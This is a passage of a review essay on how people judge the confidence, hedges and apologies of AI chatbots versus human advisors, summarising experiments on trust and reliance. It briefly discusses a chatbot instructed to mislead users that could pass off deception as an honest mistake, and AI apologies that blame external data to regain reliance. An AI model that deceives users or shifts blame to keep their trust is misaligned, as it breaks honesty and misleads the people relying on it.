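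An admission could also tell people why the advisor was wrong, which Jones's participants were bad at working out. Those who had received feedback on the always-wrong LLM knew that it made many errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was true. The difference matters because people respond better to an apology for a mistake than to one for a deliberate act, as Kim and colleagues found with the tax accountant. But a chatbot instructed to mislead people could also claim that it had made an honest mistake.

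## How confident people assume a machine to be

A listener learns more from a hedge if she had assumed the advisor was sure. A patient therefore learns more from hearing "I'm not sure" from a chatbot she thought was certain of whatever it writes than from a doctor she already suspected of guessing. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments to measure how confident people assume humans and machines are when nobody mentions confidence. In most of them, people thought a machine was surer of its choices than a person who performed equally well.

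### Reading confidence from behaviour

In the first experiment, 113 people looked at pairs of squares filled with black and white dots, like television static. One square also contained faint stripes, and participants had to say which. The program made the stripes fainter or clearer until each participant was right roughly 60% to 75% of the time.

Participants then watched "another person" and "a robot" do the same task. They saw the two squares, waited while the other chose, and then saw the chosen square highlighted. They rated how confident the other had been on a scale from 0 (not confident at all) to 100 (very confident), 88 times for the person and 88 times for the robot.

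To make the "person" and the "robot" perform equally well, Colombatto and Fleming paired each participant with one of 20 people who had done the task earlier and generated the behaviour of both from that person's record. At any level of difficulty, the two were equally likely to be right and took about the same time, so the robot was as slow and as fallible as a human.

Participants used sensible cues to judge confidence. Their ratings averaged 55 for correct choices and 45 for wrong ones, although nobody told them which were correct. They thought quick choices were more confident than slow ones. When the stripes were easy to see, they rated correct choices as more confident and wrong choices as slightly less confident. People's confidence in their own choices follows the same pattern, presumably because people tend to notice when they get an easy item wrong.

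But participants also rated the robot about 8.5 points higher than the person. The table shows this gap in the five experiments that compared the apparent confidence of a machine and a person:

| Task and description of the machine | Machine | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, robot with human-like behaviour | 54.18 | 45.65 | 8.5 |
| Stripes, robot with machine-like behaviour | 64.15 | 52.08 | 12.1 |
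| Stripes, "computer algorithm" | 56.83 | 48.04 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge, "computer algorithm" | 63.15 | 59.12 | 4.0 |
| Emotions in faces, "computer algorithm" | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

Colombatto and Fleming call the difference between the two ratings an illusion of confidence, because nothing in the behaviour justified it. The machine's average ratings of 54 to 64 are well short of certainty, which would be 100, so they don't support the strongest version of the perfect automation schema.

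The gap was widest at the start, especially among people who had watched the person first. It narrowed as they watched the robot make mistakes, but it did not disappear.

### Changing the machine and the task

In the second experiment, the "person" and the "robot" both had accuracy based on a neural network's record, and both answered after about a quarter of a second with little variation. The gap grew to 12 points. Few people could choose that quickly and consistently, so some participants may have suspected the "person" of pressing keys without looking. The third experiment kept this behaviour but removed the pictures and called the machine a computer algorithm. The gap was still almost 9 points, so it doesn't depend on a picture of a robot.

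The fourth experiment used a task closer to what people ask chatbots. Participants watched others decide which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. All the answers came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, but Colombatto and Fleming randomly labelled half of each person's answers as an algorithm's. With only the label differing, the gap in assumed confidence was 4 points.

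That result is less secure than the others (p = 0.036). The statistical model allowed for some participants giving higher ratings overall, but assumed that the gap between human and machine was the same for everyone. This assumption makes a small gap look more certain than data from 59 people justify. However, the same participants judged the algorithm more competent and more trustworthy at the end, and those comparisons do not depend on the assumption.

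Participants trusted the machine more than the person in all of the first five experiments. Colombatto and Fleming described the person only as another participant, so this result fits the order of trust that Rieger and colleagues found, with experts first, then AI, then novices.

In the sixth experiment, participants watched others decide whether a face showed fear, anger, disgust, happiness, sadness or surprise. Participants no longer rated the machine as more confident than the person, possibly because people do not expect machines to be better than humans at reading emotions. But they did not rate the person as clearly more confident either, which suggests to Colombatto and Fleming that people may also have a general tendency to see machines as confident.

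The order in which participants saw the algorithm and the person complicates this result. Those who watched the algorithm first rated it 68.9 and then rated the person 73.2. Those who watched the person first rated him 67.4 and then rated the algorithm 71.0. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make surprising mistakes about emotions raised participants' opinion of the algorithm. But whichever came second got the higher rating, and ratings also rose within each half of the experiment, so participants may just have given higher ratings as they went along.

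### Beliefs about ability as a cause

If people think machines are more confident because they think machines are more accurate, changing their beliefs about accuracy should change how confident a machine seems. The seventh experiment tested this with two algorithms, A and B. Participants first watched both do the stripes task and saw after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then watched both again without feedback, with each now right 65% of the time, and rated how confident each algorithm seemed.

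People rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 58.9 and the previously worse one's at 55.1. Believing that an algorithm is accurate therefore makes it seem more confident, even when it performs no better than another.

The effect is small compared with the gap it is meant to explain. A difference of 25 percentage points in past accuracy moved the ratings by less than 4 points, whereas replacing "person" with "robot" or "computer algorithm" moved them by 9 to 12 in the same task. Unless people believe machines are enormously better than humans at spotting stripes, something else must contribute to the gap. For instance, people may think that machines calculate their answers while humans rely on intuition. The effect may also be small because participants had seen only 44 choices from each algorithm, and a lifelong belief about machines could be stronger than one formed in a few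 minutes.

If users' beliefs about a system's accuracy are part of the cause, a developer could correct them by telling users how often the system is right, as Colombatto and Fleming suggest, without hedging its answers. But the patient would still not know whether the answer about her rash was doubtful.

### From seeming sure to being followed

The fifth experiment measured how much people relied on advice. Its 52 participants chose a square, saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then change their minds. They disagreed with the advisor on 36% of the trials and switched on 30% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from a person. For example, if the chance of switching were 16% with a person's advice, odds four times as high would make it 43% with the algorithm's.

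Colombatto and Fleming did not ask these participants how confident the advisors seemed, so the experiment cannot show that apparent confidence caused the switching. People who believe an algorithm is accurate have good reason to follow it whether or not it seems confident.

People's doubt about their own answers may also play a part. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports a separate study in which people became less confident when they believed their partner was a machine, even though the "human" and "machine" partners performed identically. People's confidence was a better predictor of whether they changed their minds than the accuracy of their first decision.

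Using real AI advice may strengthen people's belief in it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received advice from a generative AI system became more confident in the system and in themselves. The advice probably caused the change, because the researchers chose at random who would see it. In the stripes task, by contrast, people judged the machine to be less sure as they watched it. They could see the squares and recognise some of its mistakes, which is much harder for a patient reading a diagnosis.

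### Speed as an unspoken hedge

People may take a pause as a sign of doubt even when the advisor doesn't mention any. In the stripes task, participants thought slow choices were less confident, whether a person or a robot had made them. The effect was somewhat stronger for the robot.

However, seeming unsure is different from seeming wrong. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked people to imagine situations such as being an admissions officer who receives forecasts of students' success. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants judged slow human forecasts more accurate than fast ones, but slow algorithmic forecasts less accurate. They thought a delay meant more effort in both cases. But they considered forecasting difficult for humans, so effort seemed worthwhile,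 and easy for an algorithm.

A doctor who takes a while to answer may seem less sure but more likely to be right, while an algorithm that does so seems both less sure and less likely to be right. If people interpret spoken doubt the same way as a delay, which Efendić and colleagues did not test, hedging would be riskier for an algorithm than for a doctor.

Chatbots do not fit this pattern well. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people who waited two seconds for a chatbot's answer to begin found it less thoughtful than those who waited nine or twenty seconds did. Trust was high at every delay.

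Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once. But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not win more votes.

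A chatbot's speed is a poor guide to its confidence. Chen and colleagues point out that long answers take longer to generate and that heavy traffic slows responses. A patient who interprets a delay as doubt may only be noticing that the service is busy. She can learn more from a doctor's hesitation, so with a chatbot she depends more on explicit statements of uncertainty.

### What a hedge would have to correct

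None of the machines or people in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments hedged, so any conclusion about hedges is an inference. Suppose a person and a robot do the stripes task, and each announces a confidence of 40 out of 100. Going by the averages in the first experiment, an observer would have assumed about 46 for the person and 54 for the robot, so she would have to lower her estimate by about 6 points for the person and 14 for the robot. The robot's hedge would correct a larger error, but it could also surprise her more, and on the expectation-violation view, this kind of surprise reduces trust.

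The difference would be much smaller with the 4-point gap from the general-knowledge quiz. The inference also assumes that people think machines are overconfident. The ratings do not establish this, because an average of 54 is not obviously too high for choices that were right about two-thirds of the time.

Studies of real language models provide better evidence of overestimation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read the models' answers and usual explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

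People also seem to treat a plain answer as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants could rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began plainly, with words such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they usually chose to look up the answer. The study did not include a human advisor, and a doctor who says "It's an allergy" may sound just as certain.

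A hedge on one answer may not correct what people assume about the next. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies from an AI system. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants thought the AI was less confident when it refused than when it answered. But they rated its remaining answers as no more confident and no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, although they could reasonably have concluded that a system that sometimes declines to answer is more reliable when it does answer.

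The refusals also did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, although people found individual refusals less satisfying than even wrong answers. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine's admission surprises people so much that they lose faith in the whole system. But Nahar and colleagues tested refusals, which give the user no advice to follow, and did not compare the system with a human advisor.

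The gap may also be different for an expert. People could assume that a doctor is surer of a diagnosis than a chatbot is, so her hedge would be more surprising. Colombatto and Fleming compared machines only with anonymous participants. They also registered five of the seven experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old and few people had much experience with machines that could express uncertainty.

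## Chatbots that say they are not sure

When a chatbot says "I'm not sure, but I think it's an allergy", the patient has a reason to rely on it less. Whether she benefits depends on which answers she stops following and what she does instead. Researchers have measured both with chatbots but have seldom included a human advisor who hedges the same way.

### A search engine that hedged at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople cannot answer from memory. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied the tax accountant's apology.) Participants could use any resource, including the internet. Most also saw answers attributed to "AI system A", a fictional search engine built on a language model. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the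 researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

The first group of participants never heard about the AI, and the second saw its answers without hedges. For the third group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the fourth, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The experimenters chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

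| | No AI | AI, no hedge | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

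Users of the AI that said "I'm not sure" agreed with it less, had less confidence in it and were less willing to use it than users of the AI that never hedged, but they gave more correct answers. All four differences were statistically significant. Agreement and confidence were also lower, and accuracy higher, with the impersonal hedge, but those differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

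Belief in the AI's trustworthiness hardly changed, though that rating mixes ability with integrity, so opposite changes could have cancelled out.

The participants relied on the AI less and made better decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that hedging improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, without lowering it on those the AI got right. Because the AI was right half the time, accuracy would have stayed the same if agreement had fallen equally on its right and wrong answers. A likely reason for the improvement is that some people check for themselves when the AI hedges, and what they find tends to confirm a right answer and contradict a wrong one.

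The hedges only partly undid the harm from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. People in the "I'm not sure" group answered correctly 52% of the time when the AI's wrong answer carried a hedge. Overall, that group did about as well as the people without the AI.

Hedging can more easily help users when an advisor is right only half the time, because so many of its answers deserve doubt. Within the "I'm not sure" group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). At those rates, hedging at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2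 on wrong ones, so its threshold would be about 57%. These rough estimates suggest that a fairly accurate chatbot has to hedge selectively if its hedges are to help users.

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment in September 2023, when search engines of this kind were new. They also excluded 252 of 656 responses, under rules set in advance, because of concerns about the quality of online data. In later experiments, a verbal hedge also lowered people's confidence in the answer it accompanied, but the results were less encouraging on whether people then made better decisions.

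### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give. This probability partly indicates whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches users and whether hedges could convey more of it. The 301 participants read answers from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

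One way to score such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For every model, people's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with length. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted the long explanations most but were no better at telling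 right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word replies.

A patient who reads three paragraphs about allergies may feel surer of the diagnosis than one who reads a single line, but be no better able to judge it. If a chatbot hedges at the start of a long reply, the reply's length can restore some of the confidence the hedge removed.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on improbable answers and "I am sure" on probable ones. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, so the study does not show whether people would learn over time that its hedges were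 informative.

In the multiple-choice parts of the study, participants also answered the questions themselves. Matching the hedges to the model's probabilities improved their judgments but left the accuracy of their answers unchanged. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. UC Irvine, where Steyvers works, suggested in an announcement (2025) that better explanations could help users "better distinguish fact from fiction". His participants did get better at recognizing the model's wrong answers, but they had only their own knowledge to correct them, whereas Kim's participants could search the internet.

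Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out mathematically when an AI's stated confidence should help. They distinguish calibration from what they call metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an advisor's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. In their model, the user knows how likely she is to be right on her own, and she follows the AI whenever its stated confidence implies that it is at least as likely to be right.

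A chatbot can help a user more than a more accurate one does if it hedges on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a user gets 60% of questions right by herself. One chatbot gets 70 out of 100 right and never hedges, so she does best to follow it every time and gets 70. A second chatbot gets only 65 right. It answers 60 questions plainly, with 51 correct, and hedges on the other 40, with 14 correct. If she follows its plain answers and decides the hedged ones herself, she gets those 51 plus 60% of the other 40, which is 24, for a total of 75.

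If she knows nothing about the subject and would get only 25% of the hedged questions right by guessing, she should follow even the hedged answers. She would then get 65 with the rival, so the more accurate chatbot is the better choice. Li and Steyvers also conclude that only the AI's accuracy matters for people who are guessing.

An experiment tested the model with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. An AI helped each person and stated how confident it was. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence differed more between its right and wrong answers, and in some cases they did better with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one.

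### Correct answers lost to a hedge

People may reject a correct answer if the chatbot says it is unsure. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answers. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The "AI" was a script that suggested the right answer to ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

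On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles, and the system was moderately confident on the other five. People's accuracy rose after they saw the advice, by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was misleading.

Some of this gap follows from the design, because anyone who accepts confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will gain from accurate labels and lose from misleading ones. The experiment showed that people did use the labels this way, although nobody had told them whether the labels were accurate. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and always came in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap.

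The largest effect was among people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw the right one. Their odds of rejecting the AI's advice were about half their odds of accepting it when the AI was highly confident, but about six times as high when it was only slightly confident. Every suggestion carried a label, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have accepted the same advice without one.

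Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a scale from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Advice with fitting confidence labels averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading ones 2.09, a far smaller difference. Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed when the labels were misleading. Even so, a company that tuned its chatbot to these ratings would raise them about five times as much by making it sound confident as by matching its confidence to the facts.

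Hedging every wrong answer and no right ones would avoid the problem, but a real system has to decide for itself when to hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared these two kinds of hedging in an experiment where people decided whether to accept an AI system's contribution at each turn of a joint task. In one version, the researchers put hedges on exactly the 36 turns that were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right turns did not change significantly (79% and 74%).

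In another version, the system hedged whenever its own measure of uncertainty was high. These hedges landed on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones:

| Turn | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with the system's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but the system did not hedge | 56% | 62% |

The fall in acceptance of wrong turns could have been due to chance (p = 0.22). These percentages imply that if one person judged all 42 hedged turns, the hedges would lead her to reject about five more wrong turns and about five more right ones. She would judge about as many turns correctly as without the hedges, even though more than two-thirds of the hedged turns were wrong. People were already suspicious of many of the wrong turns, so hedges had less room to reduce acceptance of them.

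The wrong answers given without a hedge are also a worry, because if a chatbot sometimes hedges, people may assume it is sure when it doesn't. A patient who has seen her chatbot say "I'm not sure" about a rash may be more likely to believe a wrong answer about her medication if it comes without a hedge. However, the rise from 56% to 62% is small, and other evidence suggests the opposite.

Some researchers argue that an AI should sound surer than it is. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which exaggerated confidence sometimes made people more accurate. This can work when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But exaggerated confidence also makes the AI's errors more persuasive. In the logic puzzles, people readily followed wrong answers given with high confidence.

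### From doubting an answer to checking it

In the medical experiment, hedging seems to have helped because people could look elsewhere. When the AI hedged, people in the "I'm not sure" group said they had based their answer on their own internet search 34% of the time, compared with 23% when it answered plainly. They said they had used the AI's answer 57% of the time when it hedged and 73% when it didn't. Thirteen participants wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search for themselves. One explained, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." Eleven wrote that it had prompted them to open the links the AI provided.

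Across all the questions, however, the groups that saw hedges did not use outside sources significantly more than the group that saw none. People may have shifted their checking toward the hedged answers without checking much more overall.

People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable. In the three groups with the AI, participants said they had used their own reading of its linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some seem to have read just the titles. One wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

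In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park recorded how often participants clicked to open the source of a chatbot's answer to a trivia question before accepting or rejecting it. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers when it supported them and 16% when it was unrelated.

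This was a pilot with six participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The percentages are also hard to reconcile. If they are correct, people who had not opened the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one, even though they couldn't have known whether the source supported the answer. The rise in clicks agrees with what Kim's participants described, but the study adds little evidence.

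Checking takes time that people may not have. In Kim's experiment, participants spent 2.23 minutes on a question when the AI used the impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes when it answered plainly. The extra time is reasonable for a medical question, but if a chatbot hedged on every recipe and spelling query, users would soon learn to skip the hedge.

### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" that is the same for every answer. A company can add this notice without working out which answers are doubtful, but the notice cannot help users choose which answers to check.

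Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a more specific notice in an experiment with 508 people. A chatbot gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some participants also saw a disclaimer about its uncertain training data. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

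If a warning doesn't change anyone's opinion, a company worried about losing users may find that reassuring, but the warning probably doesn't protect anyone from a wrong answer.

The result seems to differ from that of Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that students trusted an automated aid more when they knew why it might err. Those students had watched the aid make mistakes, and the explanation helped them understand those mistakes. Someone reading about sunscreen is unlikely to catch a chatbot in an error, so a remark about its training data doesn't explain anything they have seen. A disclaimer might matter more to the patient after she has found an error in one of the chatbot's answers.

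Occasional hedges may work better as a general warning than a fixed notice. When Kim's AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people whose AI hedged some other answers with "I'm not sure" got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people whose AI never hedged. Seeing doubt about some answers may have made them more careful with the rest. But the impersonal hedge had no such effect (33%), and Nahar and colleagues found none when an AI system refused to answer some questions, so the 44% result could be due to chance.

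### Honest, limited or covering itself

If people expected machines to be flawless, they might read a hedge as a sign of malfunction. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, thought it had been unable to answer that question, for example because it had found no answer or conflicting ones. Ten thought it hedged because the question was difficult. Three thought its designers had programmed it to hedge, and one of them guessed that it added a message whenever "some sort of certainty variable" fell below a set level. Five thought it hedged to encourage users to check.

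None of these explanations describes the hedge as a breakdown. Most participants seem to have understood it much as they would a librarian's failure to find a good source. In Weiner's terms, they blamed a cause specific to the question, which need not affect the next one.

A few participants were more cynical and thought the AI was trying "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", or to avoid responsibility in case it was wrong. People suspect human experts of similar motives, and anyone who does has no reason to think the advisor is being honest. Others found the hedging unhelpful, including one who described the AI as "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

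The wording affected how people explained the uncertainty. About 21% of those who read "I'm not sure" mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who read the impersonal version. Those who read the impersonal version more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41%). This could explain why only "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the AI. Gaertig and Simmons found that "I'm not sure" also hurts human advisors more than a statement about how uncertain the event is.

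The patient's chatbot might therefore keep more of her trust by saying "Allergies and infections can look alike at this stage." But in Kim's experiment, the impersonal hedge did not reliably improve people's answers, so this wording may also lead people to keep trusting the chatbot when it is wrong.

Giving a range may avoid some of the damage, as it does for human sources. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a study in which gig drivers, who find work through apps, used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. In a survey before they used the tool, drivers who received ranges rated their trust at 4.18, against 3.34 in the comparison group. Adding verbal hedges seemed to cancel this advantage, possibly because the hedges made drivers notice errors more. Yet ranges and hedges may each have kept drivers interested in relying on the tool, even when they had trusted it less at first.

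Subtler signals may have no effect. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (2025), a chatbot showed its certainty by colour, with dark blue for about 75% and light blue for 25%. The colours had no significant effect on trust. People trusted the chatbot more if they thought it intelligent or were inclined to trust AI in general. Users can easily overlook or misread a shade of blue, just as readers of the unemployment news overlooked the word "estimated".

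### The same hedge from a person and from a machine

None of these results shows that hedging is more damaging for a machine than for a person. An experimenter would need to compare at least four conditions: a person who hedges, a person who does not, a machine that hedges and a machine that does not. The experimenter could then check whether hedging makes a larger difference for the machine. Very few researchers seem to have run such an experiment with spoken or written hedges, in medicine or any other field.

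In Kim's experiment, people's confidence in the AI was 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale when it said "I'm not sure" in half of its answers, but their confidence in a doctor who used the same words might have fallen as much or more.

Several studies cover part of the comparison between humans and machines. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes experiments in which more than 1,100 crowdworkers received advice, supposedly from a human or an AI, on tasks involving images, text and tables. People's receptiveness depended largely on whether they thought the source suited the task. But the researchers varied the source and people's beliefs about its quality, not whether the advisor admitted doubt. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues compared a scientist with a chatbot as sources of information about sunscreen, but their test of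 the disclaimer, with 508 people, included only a chatbot. Efendić and colleagues found that a delay helps human forecasts and hurts algorithmic ones, but a delay is not an admission of doubt, and people may interpret it differently.

Comparing separate studies gives mixed hints about whether admitting uncertainty helps AI as it helps human experts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students who read news articles about cancer research found a scientist more trustworthy, and no less expert, when she pointed out the limits of her own work. Expressing uncertainty did not make Kim's AI seem more trustworthy. But the scientist explained what was uncertain about a study, whereas the AI only said that it wasn't sure. People also think less of human advisors who say only that they aren't sure.

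Expressing uncertainty also seems to affect trust in people and machines similarly. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in a number more than trust in the people who reported it. Kim's participants likewise became less confident in the AI's answers but still found the system about as trustworthy as before. If they had taken the hedges as a sign of malfunction, they should have trusted the whole system less too.

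Personal hedges may work differently for machines than for people. Kim and colleagues took their wording from marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges are more persuasive when the speaker makes them personal, as in "I feel like" instead of "It feels like". But people agreed with the AI least when its hedge was personal. Perhaps people value a human's personal view but not a machine's. The phrases differ too much to be sure, since "I feel like" offers an opinion and the AI's "I'm not sure" admits a gap in knowledge.

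When an experiment shows people answers from only one AI, they judge its hedged answers against its unhedged ones. Outside the laboratory, a patient may compare a chatbot's hedged answer with what her doctor says. She might accept "I'm not sure" from the chatbot until a doctor looks at her rash and names the cause without hesitation. An experiment with only a chatbot cannot measure the effect of that comparison, however many people take part.

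A proper test would have to be large. Kim's comparison between the plain AI and the one that said "I'm not sure" involved 196 people and found a 6-point drop in agreement, significant at the usual 5% level. An experiment with all four groups has to compare two such drops, each with its own margin of error. It would need about 800 people to detect a 6-point difference between the human and machine drops with the same reliability, and about 3,100 to detect a 3-point difference. If a study of 200 people found no difference, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

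The experimenter would also have to choose carefully which human to compare with the chatbot. Rieger and colleagues found that people trust an expert more than an AI and an AI more than a novice. An experienced doctor who hedges has more trust to lose than a chatbot, and a stranger has less, so the chatbot could lose less trust than the doctor but more than the stranger.

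## Apologies from an AI and from a human expert

When the doctor calls to say "I was wrong earlier", she will probably also apologize, and she may explain what went wrong. Researchers call anything an advisor says or does to regain trust after an error trust repair. Kim and colleagues found that when an error reflects a lack of competence, as a misdiagnosis normally does, human advisors repair trust best by taking the full blame. But in the most direct comparison between an AI and a human expert, the AI did better when it blamed something else.

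### One badly wrong estimate

*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper in AI & Society, compares apologies from an AI and from a human expert. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two experiments in which participants judged people in images. Some judgments had a right answer, such as a person's weight, while others were a matter of taste, such as an attractiveness score. Each participant received advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advisor was accurate at first and then made one large, obvious error.

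What happened next depended on the group. These were the AI's responses, in paraphrase:

| Response | Content |
|---|---|
| No apology | Nothing |
| Plain apology | Sorry for the imperfect recommendation |
| Apology with an internal cause | Sorry, the tool does not yet support certain features in the image |
| Apology with an external cause | Sorry, the information fed into the AI did not include similar images |

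The researchers compared participants' weight of advice and confidence in the advice before and after the advisor's error. When the advisor erred and apologised, the weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. If the advice was 10 kg above a participant's first guess, she would move 4.5 kg less toward the AI's estimate than before the error, and 3.4 kg less toward the expert's.

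Participants may have punished the AI more, or they may have relied on it more before the error. If they had given the AI a weight of 0.8 before the error and the expert 0.6, both would have lost a little over half their influence. Logg and colleagues did find that people relied more on an algorithm's estimate of a man's weight than on other people's estimates, though their human advisors were not experts.

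Most of the drop must also come from the error itself, because a plain apology from the AI did not significantly change reliance or confidence. OwnYourAI warns that a plain apology can be harmful, but the results it lists show only that the apology did not help.

In this research, reliance fell significantly further for the AI than for the expert, but confidence did not. This may help explain why Prahl and Van Swol, who measured how much people used the advice, found a harsher reaction to the machine, while Rieger and colleagues, who used ratings of trust, did not. People might not notice, or might not report, that they have become warier of the machine. Ratings of confidence could also be less sensitive than measures of reliance, and so could have missed a real difference.

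Reliance on the AI fell more in tasks with a right answer than in tasks about taste. The expectation-violation view predicts this, since people expect a machine to estimate quantities well and have less reason to expect it to judge beauty well.

### Why blaming the data might restore reliance

In tasks with a right answer, an apology that gave a cause restored some reliance on the AI, and an external cause restored more than an internal one. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 55.27, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). Neither kind of cause restored reliance in tasks about taste, and giving a cause had no significant effect on confidence.

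The two excuses are surprisingly similar. Both confine the fault to certain images and imply that the AI handles others well. But "the tool does not yet support certain features" describes a gap in the tool's ability, while "the information did not include similar images" suggests a sound tool that lacked the right information.

In Weiner's terms, an internal cause does little damage if listeners think it will change. A doctor who misread a rash can study the case and do better. The researchers suggest that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so they expect more errors after it admits incompetence. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that participants thought humans were much better than a statistical model at learning from mistakes. The word "yet" in the internal apology hints that the AI will improve, but participants have to judge the next image before it can.

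OwnYourAI also reports that the external excuse worked better for the AI than for the human expert, on both reliance and confidence. This could mean that the excuse helped the AI, hurt the expert, or both. A doctor who blames the laboratory can sound evasive, but the same excuse from software may sound like a technical report because software has no reputation or job to protect.

### When the excuse is untrue

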